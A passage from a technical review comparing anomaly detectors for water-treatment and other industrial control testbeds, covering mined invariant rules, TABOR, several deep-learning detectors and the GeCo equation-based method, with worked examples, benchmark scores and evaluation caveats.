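| TABOR | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.779 | 0.273 | 20 of 36 | 27 |

The mined rules have the best precision in the table but also by far the most false alarms. This is possible because the false alarms are short, lasting roughly 1,000 seconds in total, against more than 37,000 seconds of correctly flagged attack. An operator would still get a false alarm for every 36 minutes of normal operation. The mined rules found twelve more attacks than the expert rules but raised 179 more false alarms, and their F1 was only 0.018 higher.

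The two sets of results differ much more on WADI, where Feng and colleagues detected all 15 types of attack and the re-run detected 43% of the attacks. How well mined rules detect attacks evidently depends a good deal on implementation and tuning.

Feng's rules cover one second and the change to the next, so they can't express how long something should last. *Anomaly detection using invariant rules in Industrial Control Systems* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adds more information about changes over time to mined rules. *TABOR* (Lin, Adepu and colleagues, 2018) instead models duration directly.

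TABOR cuts each sensor's signal into straight segments, such as a steady rise or fall. It uses them to learn a timed automaton, which is a diagram of states and permitted transitions with limits on how long each state may last. If the first tank fills from 500 to 800 millimetres at 28 millimetres a minute, the "rising" state should last about 11 minutes, and a rise lasting 20 minutes would be an anomaly. A Bayesian network then links the sensor's state to the actuators by storing how probable each combination of states is. A level that rises while the inlet is closed would get a very low probability. A third check catches values outside the range seen in training.

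An engineer can follow each of these parts. *Real-time Intrusion Detection of Cyber Physical Systems*, a thesis from TU Delft, combines the same three to locate the abnormal sensor or actuator. But TABOR's results on SWaT were modest. It originally detected 24 of the 36 attacks. In the re-run it detected 20, one more than the expert rules, but raised 27 false alarms, nine times as many as the rules did.

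### An audit with far fewer detections

Mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of SWaT's 36 attacks in an audit that Geumhwan Cho published in the journal *Mathematics* in 2026. Nijsse and colleagues, who cited the audit in September 2026, explain that rules miss attacks on stages without suitable meters and attacks whose effects are small enough to pass for normal noise.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because Feng's smaller rule set detected 15 attacks with k = 5, which is inside Cho's range. The larger set detected 31 under the same test, and the only setting that differed was θ, which sets how common a state must be before it can appear in a rule. Cho's count is therefore expected from a cautious rule set, or from a test that requires more than a few flagged seconds. False alarms that happened to coincide with attacks may also have raised the higher counts a little.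 In the re-run, false alarms were frequent enough that a 450-second attack would overlap with one about one time in five, which could account for three or four of the roughly 20 attacks that a cautious set misses.

Nijsse and colleagues saw a similar effect with far fewer rules. They mined tank balances and rules linking pumps or valves to flows, and counted an attack as detected if more than 1% of its samples broke a rule. Five rules detected 12 of 35 attacks, and nine detected 20. They had to leave out the chemical analysers because the readings shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal and attack recordings. A rule about acidity or chlorine learned from the normal recording could have raised false alarms throughout the attack recording, but a detector without such rules is unlikely to detect an attack on the chemical dosing.

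### Whether thousands of rules explain anything

Reading 33 rules at half a minute each takes about a quarter of an hour. Reading 17,737 would take nearly 150 hours, or almost four working weeks. Some mined sets are far larger. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generate Invariants for a Smart Grid* (2022) reports more than 100,000 rules from an electrical testbed, and the researchers listed and checked only a subset by hand. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) reports 4,502,209 rules mined from SWaT's normal data with a very low support threshold. Nobody can review a model of that size before using it, so it loses the main advantage of a readable model.

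A single broken rule can still explain an alarm. One of Feng's rules for WADI requires two pumps to be off whenever a third is off. If an alarm shows that rule, an operator knows which three pumps to check. In a user study, *PARs* (2023) found that people who use anomaly detectors understood short association rules better than other common kinds of explanation, and preferred them.

One faulty valve can present an operator with many broken, nearly identical rules at once, because Feng's method removes a rule only if a longer one covers exactly the same seconds. Rules that connect distant stages are the hardest to judge, since there may be no pipe or command linking the devices directly. The operator then has to decide whether the rule reflects a real dependency or only a pattern in how the plant ran during five days in 2015. The nine rules of Nijsse and colleagues avoid most of these problems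 and detect about as many attacks as the 33 expert rules, so a short list mined from logs can replace a good deal of expert work. However, raising the number of detected attacks from about 20 to more than 30 has so far taken thousands of rules.

Some recent work uses language models to make rules easier to write or read. In *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed rule sets as expensive to maintain and slow to adapt. Their system learns normal ranges for 13 statistics of each sensor's signal, such as its average and slope, under each combination of actuator states. A language model then describes each range in one sentence. These sentences are easier to read than the numbers, but an engineer must still check the numbers to verify the detector.

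*InvarLLM* (2024) uses a language model earlier in the process, to propose rules from the plant's documents, and then discards those that don't hold in the logs. This is closer to what an expert does, because each rule starts from a description of the equipment instead of a coincidence in the data. The method raised no false alarms on SWaT and WADI (100% precision), but precision doesn't measure how many attacks a detector misses.

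## Deep learning detectors on the water treatment data

Deep detectors work directly on the numerical readings, whereas rule mining first turns every reading into true-or-false statements and then looks for patterns. Six deep detectors are repeatedly compared with explainable ones: EncDec-AD, USAD, OmniAnomaly, DAGMM, GDN and NSIBF. Their published F1 scores on SWaT range from 0.39 to 0.94, and DAGMM's scores alone span most of that range.

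### EncDec-AD, step by step

In *LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection* (2016), Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues built EncDec-AD from two long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its state, between steps. Fitted weights determine how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new reading to add, so a reading from the start of the sequence can still affect the state at the end.

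To run EncDec-AD on SWaT, an engineer would scale the 51 signals to similar ranges and cut the recording into windows of, say, 30 seconds. Each window contains 1,530 numbers. The first LSTM, the encoder, processes the window and ends with a state of fixed size, which held between 40 and 90 numbers in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. The second LSTM, the decoder, starts from that state and rebuilds the window from the last second to the first.

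Ninety numbers can't store 1,530 unrelated readings, so a window can be rebuilt from them only if its readings follow regularities, such as water flowing whenever the valve is open. Training uses only normal windows and adjusts the weights of both networks to minimize the squared difference between the original and rebuilt windows, so the weights come to reflect the regularities of normal operation.

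For each moment, the detector then computes an error e = |x − x′| for every signal, where x is the reading and x′ its rebuilt value. It combines the errors into one score:

score = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

Here μ holds the average error of each signal, and Σ describes how much the errors vary and how they vary together. Both come from normal windows held out from training. If the errors vary independently, the formula reduces to a sum over the signals, where each term is the signal's error minus its average, divided by the error's standard deviation, and squared.

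In a hypothetical example, the signals from the first tank's valve MV101, flow meter FIT101 and level meter LIT101 are scaled to between 0 and 1. Their average errors are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02, with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, respectively, and the alarm threshold is 20.

| Situation | Readings (valve, flow, level) | Rebuilt values | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal filling | 1.00, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.98, 0.78, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 1.25 |
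| Attacker reports zero flow | 1.00, 0.00, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.35, 0.49 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.01 | 1,041 |
| Attacker lowers the flow reading a little | 1.00, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.98, 0.71, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 2 |

In the second row, the rebuilt values fall between those for an open valve with flow and those for a closed valve without flow, because the training data contained no examples of an open valve without flow. Both errors are large, so the detector raises an alarm. In the third row, the network rebuilds the false flow reading almost perfectly, so the score stays low and the detector misses the attack. Shen (2025), in *Learn Hybrid Prototypes for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, calls this over-generalisation and describes it as a frequent problem with detectors of this type.

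Malhotra and colleagues tested EncDec-AD on recordings of power demand, a space shuttle valve, a heartbeat and engines, but not on SWaT. Their earlier LSTM, which forecasts the next reading instead of reconstructing the current one, did better on predictable signals. On power demand, it scored 0.90 against EncDec-AD's 0.77 on a version of F1 that gives most of the weight to precision. EncDec-AD did better on an engine whose controls changed too erratically to forecast. A water plant run by fixed PLC programs is closer to the predictable case, and an LSTM forecaster later beat EncDec-AD on SWaT, by 0.812 to 0.748 with point adjustment.

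*Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) still uses this method, applying it to one sensor at a time with a threshold set from normal data. A detector that checks each sensor separately could not catch the zero-flow attack in the table, because a flow of zero is normal when the valve is closed.

### How the other five networks differ

**USAD.** Audibert, Michiardi and colleagues (2020), in *USAD*, addressed the problem in the third row of the table, where a small anomaly produces a small error. Their network has one encoder and two decoders, which form two autoencoders, AE1 and AE2 (an autoencoder is any network that compresses its input and rebuilds it). At first, training fits both to rebuild normal windows. It then also passes AE1's output through AE2 and adjusts the two in opposite directions, AE1 to bring the final result closer to the original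 window and AE2 to push it further away. This opposition is what "adversarial training" means. It gains weight as training goes on, and by the tenth pass through the data it makes up 90% of the objective. The score for a window W is

score = α·‖W − AE1(W)‖ + β·‖W − AE2(AE1(W))‖

where the bars measure the size of a difference and α + β = 1. The second term is meant to enlarge small departures that the first would miss. An operator can change α without retraining. On SWaT, raising it from 0 to 0.9 cut the falsely flagged moments from 604 to 299 and the correctly flagged ones from 35,616 to 34,028. The gain from the more complicated training was modest, since a plain autoencoder reached a point-wise F1 of 0.770 in the same test and USAD reached 0.792.

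**OmniAnomaly.** Su, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust anomaly detection for multivariate time series through stochastic recurrent neural network*, combined a recurrent network with a variational autoencoder, which works with probability distributions instead of single values. This lets OmniAnomaly estimate how probable each reading is. Suppose it predicts a flow of 2.5, with a spread of 0.05 while the pump runs steadily and 0.5 while a valve is moving. A reading of 2.2 is six spreads from the prediction in the steady case, which is very improbable, but only 0.6 spreads away while the valve is moving, which is unremarkable. EncDec-AD scores errors using the same μ and Σ in both situations.

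**DAGMM** (deep autoencoding Gaussian mixture model) uses an autoencoder to compress the readings to a few numbers, then models how normal readings cluster in that compressed form, using several Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. A reading scores high if it falls where normal readings are rare. If one cluster holds the readings of a filling tank and another those of a draining tank, a reading between the clusters scores high even when every individual value is within its usual range. DAGMM was not designed for time series, so it ignores the order of the readings unless the user gives it readings from several moments at once.

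*Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Deng and Hooi, 2021) introduces the **graph deviation network (GDN)**, which learns which signals are related. Training gives each signal a list of 64 numbers, and the network links the signal to the 15 others whose lists are most similar. It then forecasts the signal from its own last five samples and those of its neighbours, with a fitted weight for each neighbour. The detector subtracts the signal's median error from each forecast error and divides by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the errors. This stops a noisy signal from dominating the plant's score, which is the largest result among the 51 signals, smoothed over time. Giving all neighbours equal weight reduced F1 from 0.81 to 0.68, while linking every signal to every other one lowered it only to 0.78.

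**NSIBF.** *Time Series Anomaly Detection for Cyber-physical Systems via Neural System Identification* (Feng and Tian, 2021) starts from the state-space models that control engineers use, a different approach from the mined rules Feng had led work on two years earlier. A state-space model assumes that the plant has a hidden state, such as the true water level, which the sensors measure with noise. One equation predicts the next state, and another predicts the sensor readings from the state. NSIBF replaces both equations with neural networks.

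The detector then applies Bayesian filtering, which tracks the uncertainty of the state estimate. Suppose there is only one signal, and the model predicts a level of 500 millimetres. The variance is 16 for the predicted state and 9 for sensor noise, so the reading should have a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5. A reading of 510 is 10 away from the prediction, which gives a score of 10/5 = 2. The filter then moves its estimate 16/25 of the way towards the reading, to 506.4. If the prediction had been less certain, with a total standard deviation of 20, the same reading would have scored only 0.5. The filter accounts for most of NSIBF's advantage. NSIBF scored 0.919 on SWaT with point adjustment, against 0.815 when Feng and Tian used the same network's prediction errors directly.

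### The original SWaT scores

Of the six networks, only USAD, GDN and NSIBF have SWaT scores from their own inventors. The scores for the other three come from researchers who used them as baselines.

| Network | Tested by | Point-wise F1 | Point-adjusted F1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncDec-AD | Feng and Tian | not given | 0.748 | Best on test data |
| USAD | Audibert and colleagues, its inventors | 0.792 | 0.846 | Best on test data |
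| OmniAnomaly | Audibert and colleagues | 0.782 | 0.833 | Best on test data |
| DAGMM | Audibert and colleagues | 0.551 | 0.797 | Best on test data |
| GDN | Deng and Hooi, its inventors | 0.81 | not given | Highest score on normal validation data |
| NSIBF | Feng and Tian, its inventors | not given | 0.919 | Best on test data |

NSIBF's 0.919 and GDN's 0.81 are not comparable, because a random score reaches 0.969 under point adjustment. GDN was tested more strictly, since Deng and Hooi set its threshold without using the attack labels. Feng and Tian also tested isolation forest, an older method that uses no neural network and looks for readings that a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. It scored 0.850, above USAD, DAGMM and EncDec-AD.

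The point-wise F1 scores of USAD, OmniAnomaly and GDN have a different weakness, because nearly all of each score could come from detecting the ten-hour attack. All three detectors have a precision of 0.98 or 0.99 and a recall between 0.65 and 0.68, and detecting that attack alone would give a recall of 0.64.

### Why the scores spread so widely

DAGMM's reported scores vary widely with how it is tested. Deng and Hooi report 0.39, Audibert and colleagues 0.551, or 0.797 with point adjustment, and Feng and Tian 0.835. *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection via Dynamic Graph Forecasting* (2023) reports 0.818. Point adjustment explains the largest step, from 0.551 to 0.797. Feng and Tian also gave DAGMM twelve consecutive five-second samples at a time, or one minute of data, which let it pick up changes over time.

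DAGMM's scores of 0.39 and 0.551 differ almost entirely because of false alarms, not point adjustment. It flagged about the same share of attack time in both tests, 70% and 67%, but its precision was 0.27 in the first and 0.47 in the second. Deng and Hooi took some of their baseline figures from an earlier paper, so those figures depend on the data preparation and threshold the earlier researchers used.

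Published scores for the same baseline can differ widely. Deng and Hooi report an F1 of 0.23 for principal component analysis on SWaT, while Sarfraz and colleagues and Sehili and Zhang all got more than 0.8 with the same method. That difference of about 0.6 is far larger than any gap between the six networks under a single protocol. A reader who saw only the 0.23 would conclude that deep learning had greatly improved detection on this plant.

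Data preparation matters so much on SWaT partly because the plant behaved differently in the two recordings. Macas, Wu and Fuertes (2024), in *An Attention-Based Deep Generative Model for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, point out that many signals are distributed differently in the training and test data, which can cause false alarms. The result can therefore change depending on whether researchers drop the first hours, when the tanks were still filling, and how they average and rescale the readings. Some early studies also covered less of the plant. Macas and colleagues mention an LSTM forecaster that detected nine of ten attacks with four false positives, but only in the first stage.

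### Deep detectors in the 2026 benchmark

The lowest recent scores come from *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches* (Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek, 2026), which tested five deep architectures on SWaT, none of them among the six above. The best was AE-CNN, an autoencoder that detects short local patterns in each window, with an F1 of 0.509. The other four scored between 0.256 and 0.364. Results varied by no more than 0.005 across ten runs, so unlucky initial weights don't explain the low scores.

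The threshold isn't the whole explanation either, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, was only 0.474 for AE-CNN, while Sarfraz and colleagues measured about 0.76 for GDN. A more likely cause is the choice of test data. Gümüş and colleagues split the recording by time, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the test portion was under attack.

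One of their networks, CNN1D, had an accuracy of 0.9388, so it misclassified 6.12% of test moments. Its F1 of 0.3385 implies that correctly detected attack moments made up another 1.57%. Even if every error was a missed attack, attacks filled at most 7.7% of the test portion. That portion was 15% of SWaT's eleven days, or about 142,000 seconds. The ten-hour attack would fill a quarter of that, so it can't have been in the test portion.

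AE-CNN's score of 0.509 is less of an outlier than it looks, because the networks that scored near 0.8 had the long, easy attack in their test data and AE-CNN had only shorter ones. AE-CNN still did much better than a constant alarm, which would score at most 0.14 on its test data. The benchmark doesn't show that AE-CNN is worse than USAD or GDN, because nobody ran them on the same split.

Other re-evaluations from the same period gave higher results. *iADCPS* (2025), which builds on NSIBF's architecture, again found an F1 above 0.90 for NSIBF on SWaT, the best among the detectors that do not update themselves. Shi and colleagues, who recalculated the threshold from recent scores, reported results that work out to an F1 of about 0.73 for NSIBF. They also replaced NSIBF's score with their own, which removed the filter and may explain part of the drop.

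### What the networks do well

None of the six detectors needs a description of the plant. An engineer supplies a recording of normal operation and a few settings, such as the window length. The settings can be chosen without recorded attacks. Feng and Tian, for example, replaced random moments of normal validation data with random values and chose the version of NSIBF that best detected the replacements.

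The training data doesn't have to be perfect. When Audibert and colleagues added noise to part of USAD's training data, F1 changed little until the noise affected about 10% of time points. Feng's rule mining is much more sensitive to bad data, because one bad second can eliminate a rule.

The networks also cover parts of the plant that the expert rules left out, such as the pressure meter DPIT301. EncDec-AD and GDN compute an error for each of the 51 signals. NSIBF scores only the 25 sensors and uses the 26 actuator states as inputs. Even with an error for every signal, GDN missed 24 of 35 attacks when Sehili and Zhang tested it.

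The most distinctive strength of deep learning detectors is finding unusual combinations of values that nobody thought to write a rule for. In the clearest example, which comes from outside industrial control, Audibert and colleagues ran USAD on data from the advertising business of Orange, a French telecoms company. A configuration error had increased the number of advertisements shown and lowered their average price, so revenue stayed level and staff took 24 hours to notice. USAD detected the incident in less than 30 minutes. Limits on individual figures would have caught the error only if one had been set on the number of advertisements or their price, and staff were mostly watching revenue.

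### What a bare score leaves open

When the rule "MV101 open ⇒ FIT101 > 0.1" breaks, an operator knows which two devices have conflicting readings and can inspect the pipe. The score of 1,041 in the worked example shows only that the readings are far from normal. It has no physical unit, so the operator can't use it to tell how much water is missing or how soon the tank will overflow. The same score could come from an attack, a worn pump or a harmless operating mode absent from the training data.

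Looking at the errors behind the score helps, but it can point to the wrong device. In the worked example, the attacker falsified the flow meter, but the valve contributed 784 of the 1,041 points. The detector normally reconstructs the valve's values so accurately that an error of 0.30 stands out more. An operator who started with the largest contribution would inspect a valve that was working correctly.

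Something similar happened in a recorded attack on WADI, the water distribution testbed. The attacker sent false readings from a flow meter, all within its normal range, and GDN gave its highest score to the valve that controls that flow. Deng and Hooi count this as a success because the meter was among the signals GDN linked most strongly to the valve. The operator still had to compare the predicted and measured curves to work out whether the meter or the valve was wrong.

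## GeCo: one fitted equation for each sensor

GeCo also compares predicted curves with measured ones, but it makes each prediction with a short equation that an engineer can read. Wolsing and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. Like the six networks, it learns from a recording of normal operation, fitting a separate equation for each sensor and actuator. Each equation predicts the value at the next sample, which on SWaT is one second later.

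### Finding the equations

Each equation takes the signal's current value x and adds a correction based on up to three signals, written here as u₁, u₂ and u₃. GeCo has two templates for this:

additive: next value = a·x + b₀ + b₁·u₁ + b₂·u₂ + b₃·u₃

multiplicative: next value = a·x + b₀ + b·u₁·u₂·u₃

The coefficient a describes what the signal does when nothing acts on it. A water level stays constant, so a is 1, while an unheated tank cools down, so a is slightly below 1. The multiplicative template suits cases where several conditions must all hold. For example, if 1 means on or open and 0 means off or closed, the product of a pump's state and a valve's state is 1 only when water can flow.

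GeCo tries both templates with every set of up to three signals. For each combination, it fits the coefficients on the first 80% of the training data by least squares, which minimises the squared differences between predicted and recorded values. It then keeps the equation with the smallest average squared error. For a tank level, an equation with both flows has a smaller error than one with only the inflow, which would be wrong whenever the outlet pump ran.

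With a limit of two inputs, the search found this equation for the first tank in SWaT:

next LIT101 = LIT101 + 0.192·FIT101 − 0.197·FIT201 + 0.009

This is the tank's water balance, which nobody had given to the program. The level is in millimetres and the flows are in cubic metres an hour. A flow of 1 cubic metre an hour delivers 278 cubic centimetres a second, so the coefficient 0.192 implies a tank floor of about 1.45 square metres, and 0.197 implies 1.41.

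The equation is approximate. In a perfect balance, the two coefficients would be equal and the constant would be zero, but this equation predicts that the water level in a tank with no flow will rise 32 millimetres an hour. The error has little effect because GeCo predicts only one second ahead and starts each prediction from the latest reading.

Engineers can also add templates for processes that the two standard ones describe badly. Wolsing and colleagues tried this on HAI, where hot water flows into a tank. In their extra template, the change in the tank's temperature depends on how much hotter the incoming water is than the water in the tank, and on the ratio of inflow to the water already there. GeCo then identified the right flow, level and temperature sensors automatically.

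The search limits each equation to three inputs but does not otherwise favour short equations. It keeps an extra input that reduces the error even slightly, so an equation can include a signal that moved with the target only by coincidence during training. An engineer should check the equations for such inputs, but SWaT has only 48 equations, compared with thousands of mined rules.

### From residuals to an alarm

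Suppose LIT101 reads 600 millimetres, the inflow is 2.5 cubic metres an hour and the pump is off. The equation predicts a level of 600 + 0.192 × 2.5 + 0.009 = 600.489 a second later. If the meter then reads 600.6, the residual is 0.111.

Small residuals like this are normal because readings are noisy. A threshold on single residuals would have to be above the noise, and a slow attack could stay below it. GeCo therefore uses a cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which adds up residuals over time:

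C_new = max(0, C_old + |residual| − δ)

The drift term δ is the average residual in training plus one standard deviation. Most residuals in normal operation are smaller than δ, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero. GeCo raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold T, which is the largest sum seen in training multiplied by a safety factor S (1.42 on SWaT). Each signal has its own δ and T.

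In one SWaT attack, the attacker made LIT101 climb by 1 millimetre a second. In a simple version of this attack, suppose the attacker adds 1 millimetre a second to the true change, δ is 0.4, and the largest sum in training was 4. The threshold is then 1.42 × 4 = 5.68.

| Second | True level | False reading | Predicted reading | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600.5 | 601.5 | 600.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
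| 2 | 601.0 | 603.0 | 602.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 604.4 | 613.4 | 612.4 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 604.9 | 614.9 | 613.9 | 1.0 | 6.0 (alarm) |

The residual stays at 1 because each prediction starts from the previous false reading, so every second adds 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to the sum. The alarm comes after ten seconds, when the reading is only 10 millimetres too high. A rule that only checks for a level above 810 millimetres would take more than two minutes to raise an alarm.

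A slower attack could avoid the alarm. If the attacker adds only 0.3 millimetres a second, the residual stays below δ, apart from noise, so the sum doesn't grow. After ten minutes the reading would be 180 millimetres too high.

GeCo also caps the sum at T + G·δ, where G is a second setting, 5.98 on SWaT. In the example the cap is 8.07. Without it, ten minutes of the 1-millimetre attack would raise the sum to 360, and the jump back to the true level at the end would add almost 600 more. With normal residuals of 0.2, the sum would then take about 80 minutes to fall below the threshold, compared with about 12 seconds with the cap. The drawback is that the alarm would also last only about 12 seconds if an attack made the reading jump once and the false reading then followed the tank's real changes.

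Summing the residuals also helps detect attacks on pumps. When an attacker forced P101 to stay off, the individual residuals gave no clear sign of an attack, but their sum crossed the threshold.

### Results on SWaT

Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with five other detectors. They had already adapted or rebuilt these for IPAL, a software framework that converts industrial recordings into a common format. TABOR and Invariant, the mined rules of Feng and colleagues, appeared in the previous comparison with expert rules. The other three are new here:

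- **SIMPLE** combines four basic checks on individual signals. They look for values outside the usual range, changes that are too fast, signals that stay constant for too long or too short a time, and unusual frequencies of particular values. Each check allows a wide margin. If a level varied between 500 and 800 millimetres in training, the range check raises an alarm only below 350 or above 950.
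- **PASAD** uses singular value decomposition, a linear method related to principal component analysis, to measure how far a signal's recent pattern has moved from the patterns in training.
- **Seq2SeqNN** is a neural network of a type first used for translation. It predicts the plant's next readings from roughly the last 99 seconds and accumulates the errors.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | eTaF1 | Attacks detected | Separate false alarms |
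|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 0.948 | 0.790 | 0.862 | 0.702 | 31 of 36 | 4 |
| SIMPLE | 0.707 | 0.867 | 0.779 | 0.523 | 27 of 36 | 18 |
| TABOR | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.779 | 0.273 | 20 of 36 | 27 |
| Invariant | 0.973 | 0.691 | 0.808 | 0.386 | 31 of 36 | 182 |
| Seq2SeqNN | 0.440 | 0.109 | 0.175 | 0.449 | 27 of 36 | 36 |
| PASAD | 0.324 | 0.715 | 0.446 | 0.075 | 16 of 36 | 14 |

GeCo detected 86.1% of attacks, as many as the mined rules, but raised only 4 false alarms, or one for every 27 hours of normal operation, while the mined rules raised 182. GeCo's lead is larger on eTaF1 than on F1, so it doesn't come mainly from the ten-hour attack. The 33 expert rules raised 3 false alarms but detected only 19 attacks.

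The 31 detections leave five missed attacks, although the text of the GeCo paper gives the number as six. SIMPLE also missed all six, and TABOR, Seq2SeqNN and PASAD all missed the same five of them. The mined rules caught two of the six, but they raised so many false alarms that they may have caught them by chance. Some of the missed attacks may have left little trace in the recorded signals. GeCo can check only the signals it receives, and *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) reports better scores on constructed attacks after adding values recovered from network traffic.

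The comparison may slightly favour GeCo. Wolsing and colleagues chose S and G separately for each dataset, and the only comparison of settings they describe uses scores on the attack recordings. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) describes a search for good settings "with reasonable effort" for four of the other detectors. On SWaT, however, GeCo's eTaF1 changed little over a wide range of S and G, so careful tuning probably explains only a small part of its lead.

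A test on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, avoids this problem because GeCo ran with both settings at their default of 1. After training on 5.5 hours of data, it detected all five attacks without a false alarm, with an F1 of 0.960 and an eTaF1 of 0.980. PASAD detected the attacks later than GeCo did. Five attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result shows that GeCo can work on a new process without tuning.

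### Only one deep network among the rivals

Seq2SeqNN is the only deep network in the comparison, and its F1 of 0.175 understates its performance. A constant alarm would score about 0.22. According to Wolsing, the network's score is low because it missed SWaT's longest attack. It still detected 27 of the 36 attacks, and it had a higher eTaF1 than TABOR, the mined rules and PASAD.

The low score doesn't seem to come from a faulty copy of the network. *IPAL* (2021) reports using the published code and trained models, and the anomaly score matched the original on the one SWaT attack chosen for comparison. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (Kim, Yun and Kim, 2019) reports detecting 29 attacks, but that count includes alarms raised up to 15 minutes after an attack ended. It also reports finding 25 of the 53 attacked points, so the network's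 output can give some indication of where an attack took place.

GeCo's win over one network from 2019 is limited evidence against deep learning, because the comparison leaves out GDN, NSIBF and the other networks with better published scores on SWaT. In the 2026 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the network STAGER reached an F1 of 0.873 and an eTaF1 of 0.715, slightly above GeCo's 0.862 and 0.702. Gaps of about 0.01 between separate studies mean little, because data preparation and thresholds can shift a score by much more. GeCo's short equations therefore probably perform about as well on SWaT as a strong recent network.

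### Results on the other datasets

The WADI dataset has 14 attacks on a water distribution testbed, and HAI has 50 on a testbed that includes a boiler and simulated power generation. BATADAL has 14 attacks on a model of a town's water network, with one reading an hour. SIMPLE came closest to GeCo on all three datasets by F1 and eTaF1.

| Dataset | Detector | F1 | eTaF1 | Attacks detected | Separate false alarms |
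|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADI | GeCo | 0.477 | 0.697 | 11 of 14 | 0 |
| WADI | SIMPLE | 0.498 | 0.544 | 9 of 14 | 8 |
| WADI | Seq2SeqNN | 0.205 | 0.371 | 9 of 14 | 7 |
| HAI | GeCo | 0.639 | 0.694 | 45 of 50 | 8 |
| HAI | SIMPLE | 0.547 | 0.717 | 44 of 50 | 4 |
| HAI | Seq2SeqNN | 0.060 | 0.042 | 13 of 50 | 14 |
| BATADAL | GeCo | 0.823 | 0.924 | 14 of 14 | 0 |
| BATADAL | SIMPLE | 0.472 | 0.457 | 10 of 14 | 4 |
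| BATADAL | Seq2SeqNN | 0.096 | 0.110 | 2 of 14 | 1 |

GeCo had a lower F1 than SIMPLE on WADI because it flagged only 32% of the attack time, against 44% for SIMPLE. But its alarms were more precise, and it detected two more attacks. On HAI, SIMPLE had the better eTaF1 and half as many false alarms, while GeCo detected one more attack. That is a small advantage for a method that needs far more computation than SIMPLE's four basic checks.

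HAI was also the hardest dataset to tune. GeCo used a safety factor of 8.02 on it, whereas Wolsing and colleagues advise operators to start at about 1.5. An operator with a similar plant and no recorded attacks would have little evidence for choosing such a high value, other than the frequent false alarms a low one might cause.

GeCo's clearest success is on BATADAL, where it detected all 14 attacks. The mined rules also detected all 14, but with 865 false alarms. Hourly readings leave large, noisy residuals, and GeCo allows for this by setting each signal's threshold from its training residuals.

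Wolsing and colleagues also tested GeCo with two undetected attacks in the training data. F1 fell by an average of four percentage points, and by nine on HAI, where the share of attacks detected fell by 12 points. An attack in the training data can raise an affected signal's largest training sum so much that later attacks on that signal no longer reach the threshold. The equations for other signals can still work normally, which limits the drop in detection.

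### How well the alarms explain an attack

Every GeCo alarm belongs to one signal, so an operator has a place to start looking. To measure how close that signal is to the attack, Wolsing and colleagues linked two signals in a graph if one appears in the other's equation, then counted the links, or hops, between each alarm and the attacked component. An alarm on the attacked signal itself is at zero hops, and an alarm on a directly linked signal is at one. The average over all four datasets was 0.5 hops.

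GeCo can raise an alarm on a sensor that is working correctly if an attacker changes another reading used in its equation. Suppose an attacker sets the inflow reading FIT101 to zero while the tank is filling. LIT101 correctly shows the level rising by 0.489 millimetres a second, but its equation now predicts a rise of only 0.009. The residual is 0.48, and with the δ and threshold of the earlier example, GeCo raises an alarm on LIT101 after a little over a minute. The operator can see from the equation that one of three devices must be wrong, either LIT101 or one of the two flow meters, and can check those.

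The 0.5 average makes the result look slightly better than it is because it leaves out signals with no links, such as the backup pump P102. Each hop is also a link in the fitted equations rather than a pipe, so two signals can be neighbours in the graph but far apart in the plant if the search picked an input by coincidence.

The six interviews tested whether people can use these alarms. Each lasted about 35 minutes and began with a practice attack. Participants misread only one of the 18 attack cases, and three of the six recognised the false alarm. One participant who did not recognise it pointed out that people who run a plant every day would know whether its behaviour was expected. Another participant thought that GeCo's selection of relevant signals would speed up their reaction. Three asked whether they could test GeCo at their own sites.

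Seventeen correct answers out of 18 is a good result, but the sample is very small. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 73% to nearly 100%. The real uncertainty is larger because the same six people each answered three times. For the false alarm, three out of six gives an interval of 12% to 88%, which is too wide to be useful.

Only one of the four alarms in the interviews was false, but false alarms matter more in practice because most plants are rarely attacked. At the SWaT rate of about one false alarm a day, almost every alarm an operator sees would be false, and after a few months the operator might stop investigating. The study shows that engineers can follow GeCo's alarms when there is an attack to find, but it provides very little evidence of how reliably they would dismiss false alarms.

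### The cost of searching for short equations

On a system with 128 processor threads, GeCo took 15.1 hours to train on SWaT and 46.9 days on WADI. On a single thread, it would take about 80 days for SWaT and 16 years for WADI. Training took 1.3 days on HAI and less than four minutes on BATADAL, which has only about 8,000 training samples. Mining rules for SWaT took 9.5 hours on the same hardware, while Seq2SeqNN trained in two hours on six graphics processors.

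The training time grows so quickly because GeCo tries every combination of inputs. For n signals, two templates and up to three inputs, the number of equations to fit is

2 · n · [1 + n + n(n−1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)/6]

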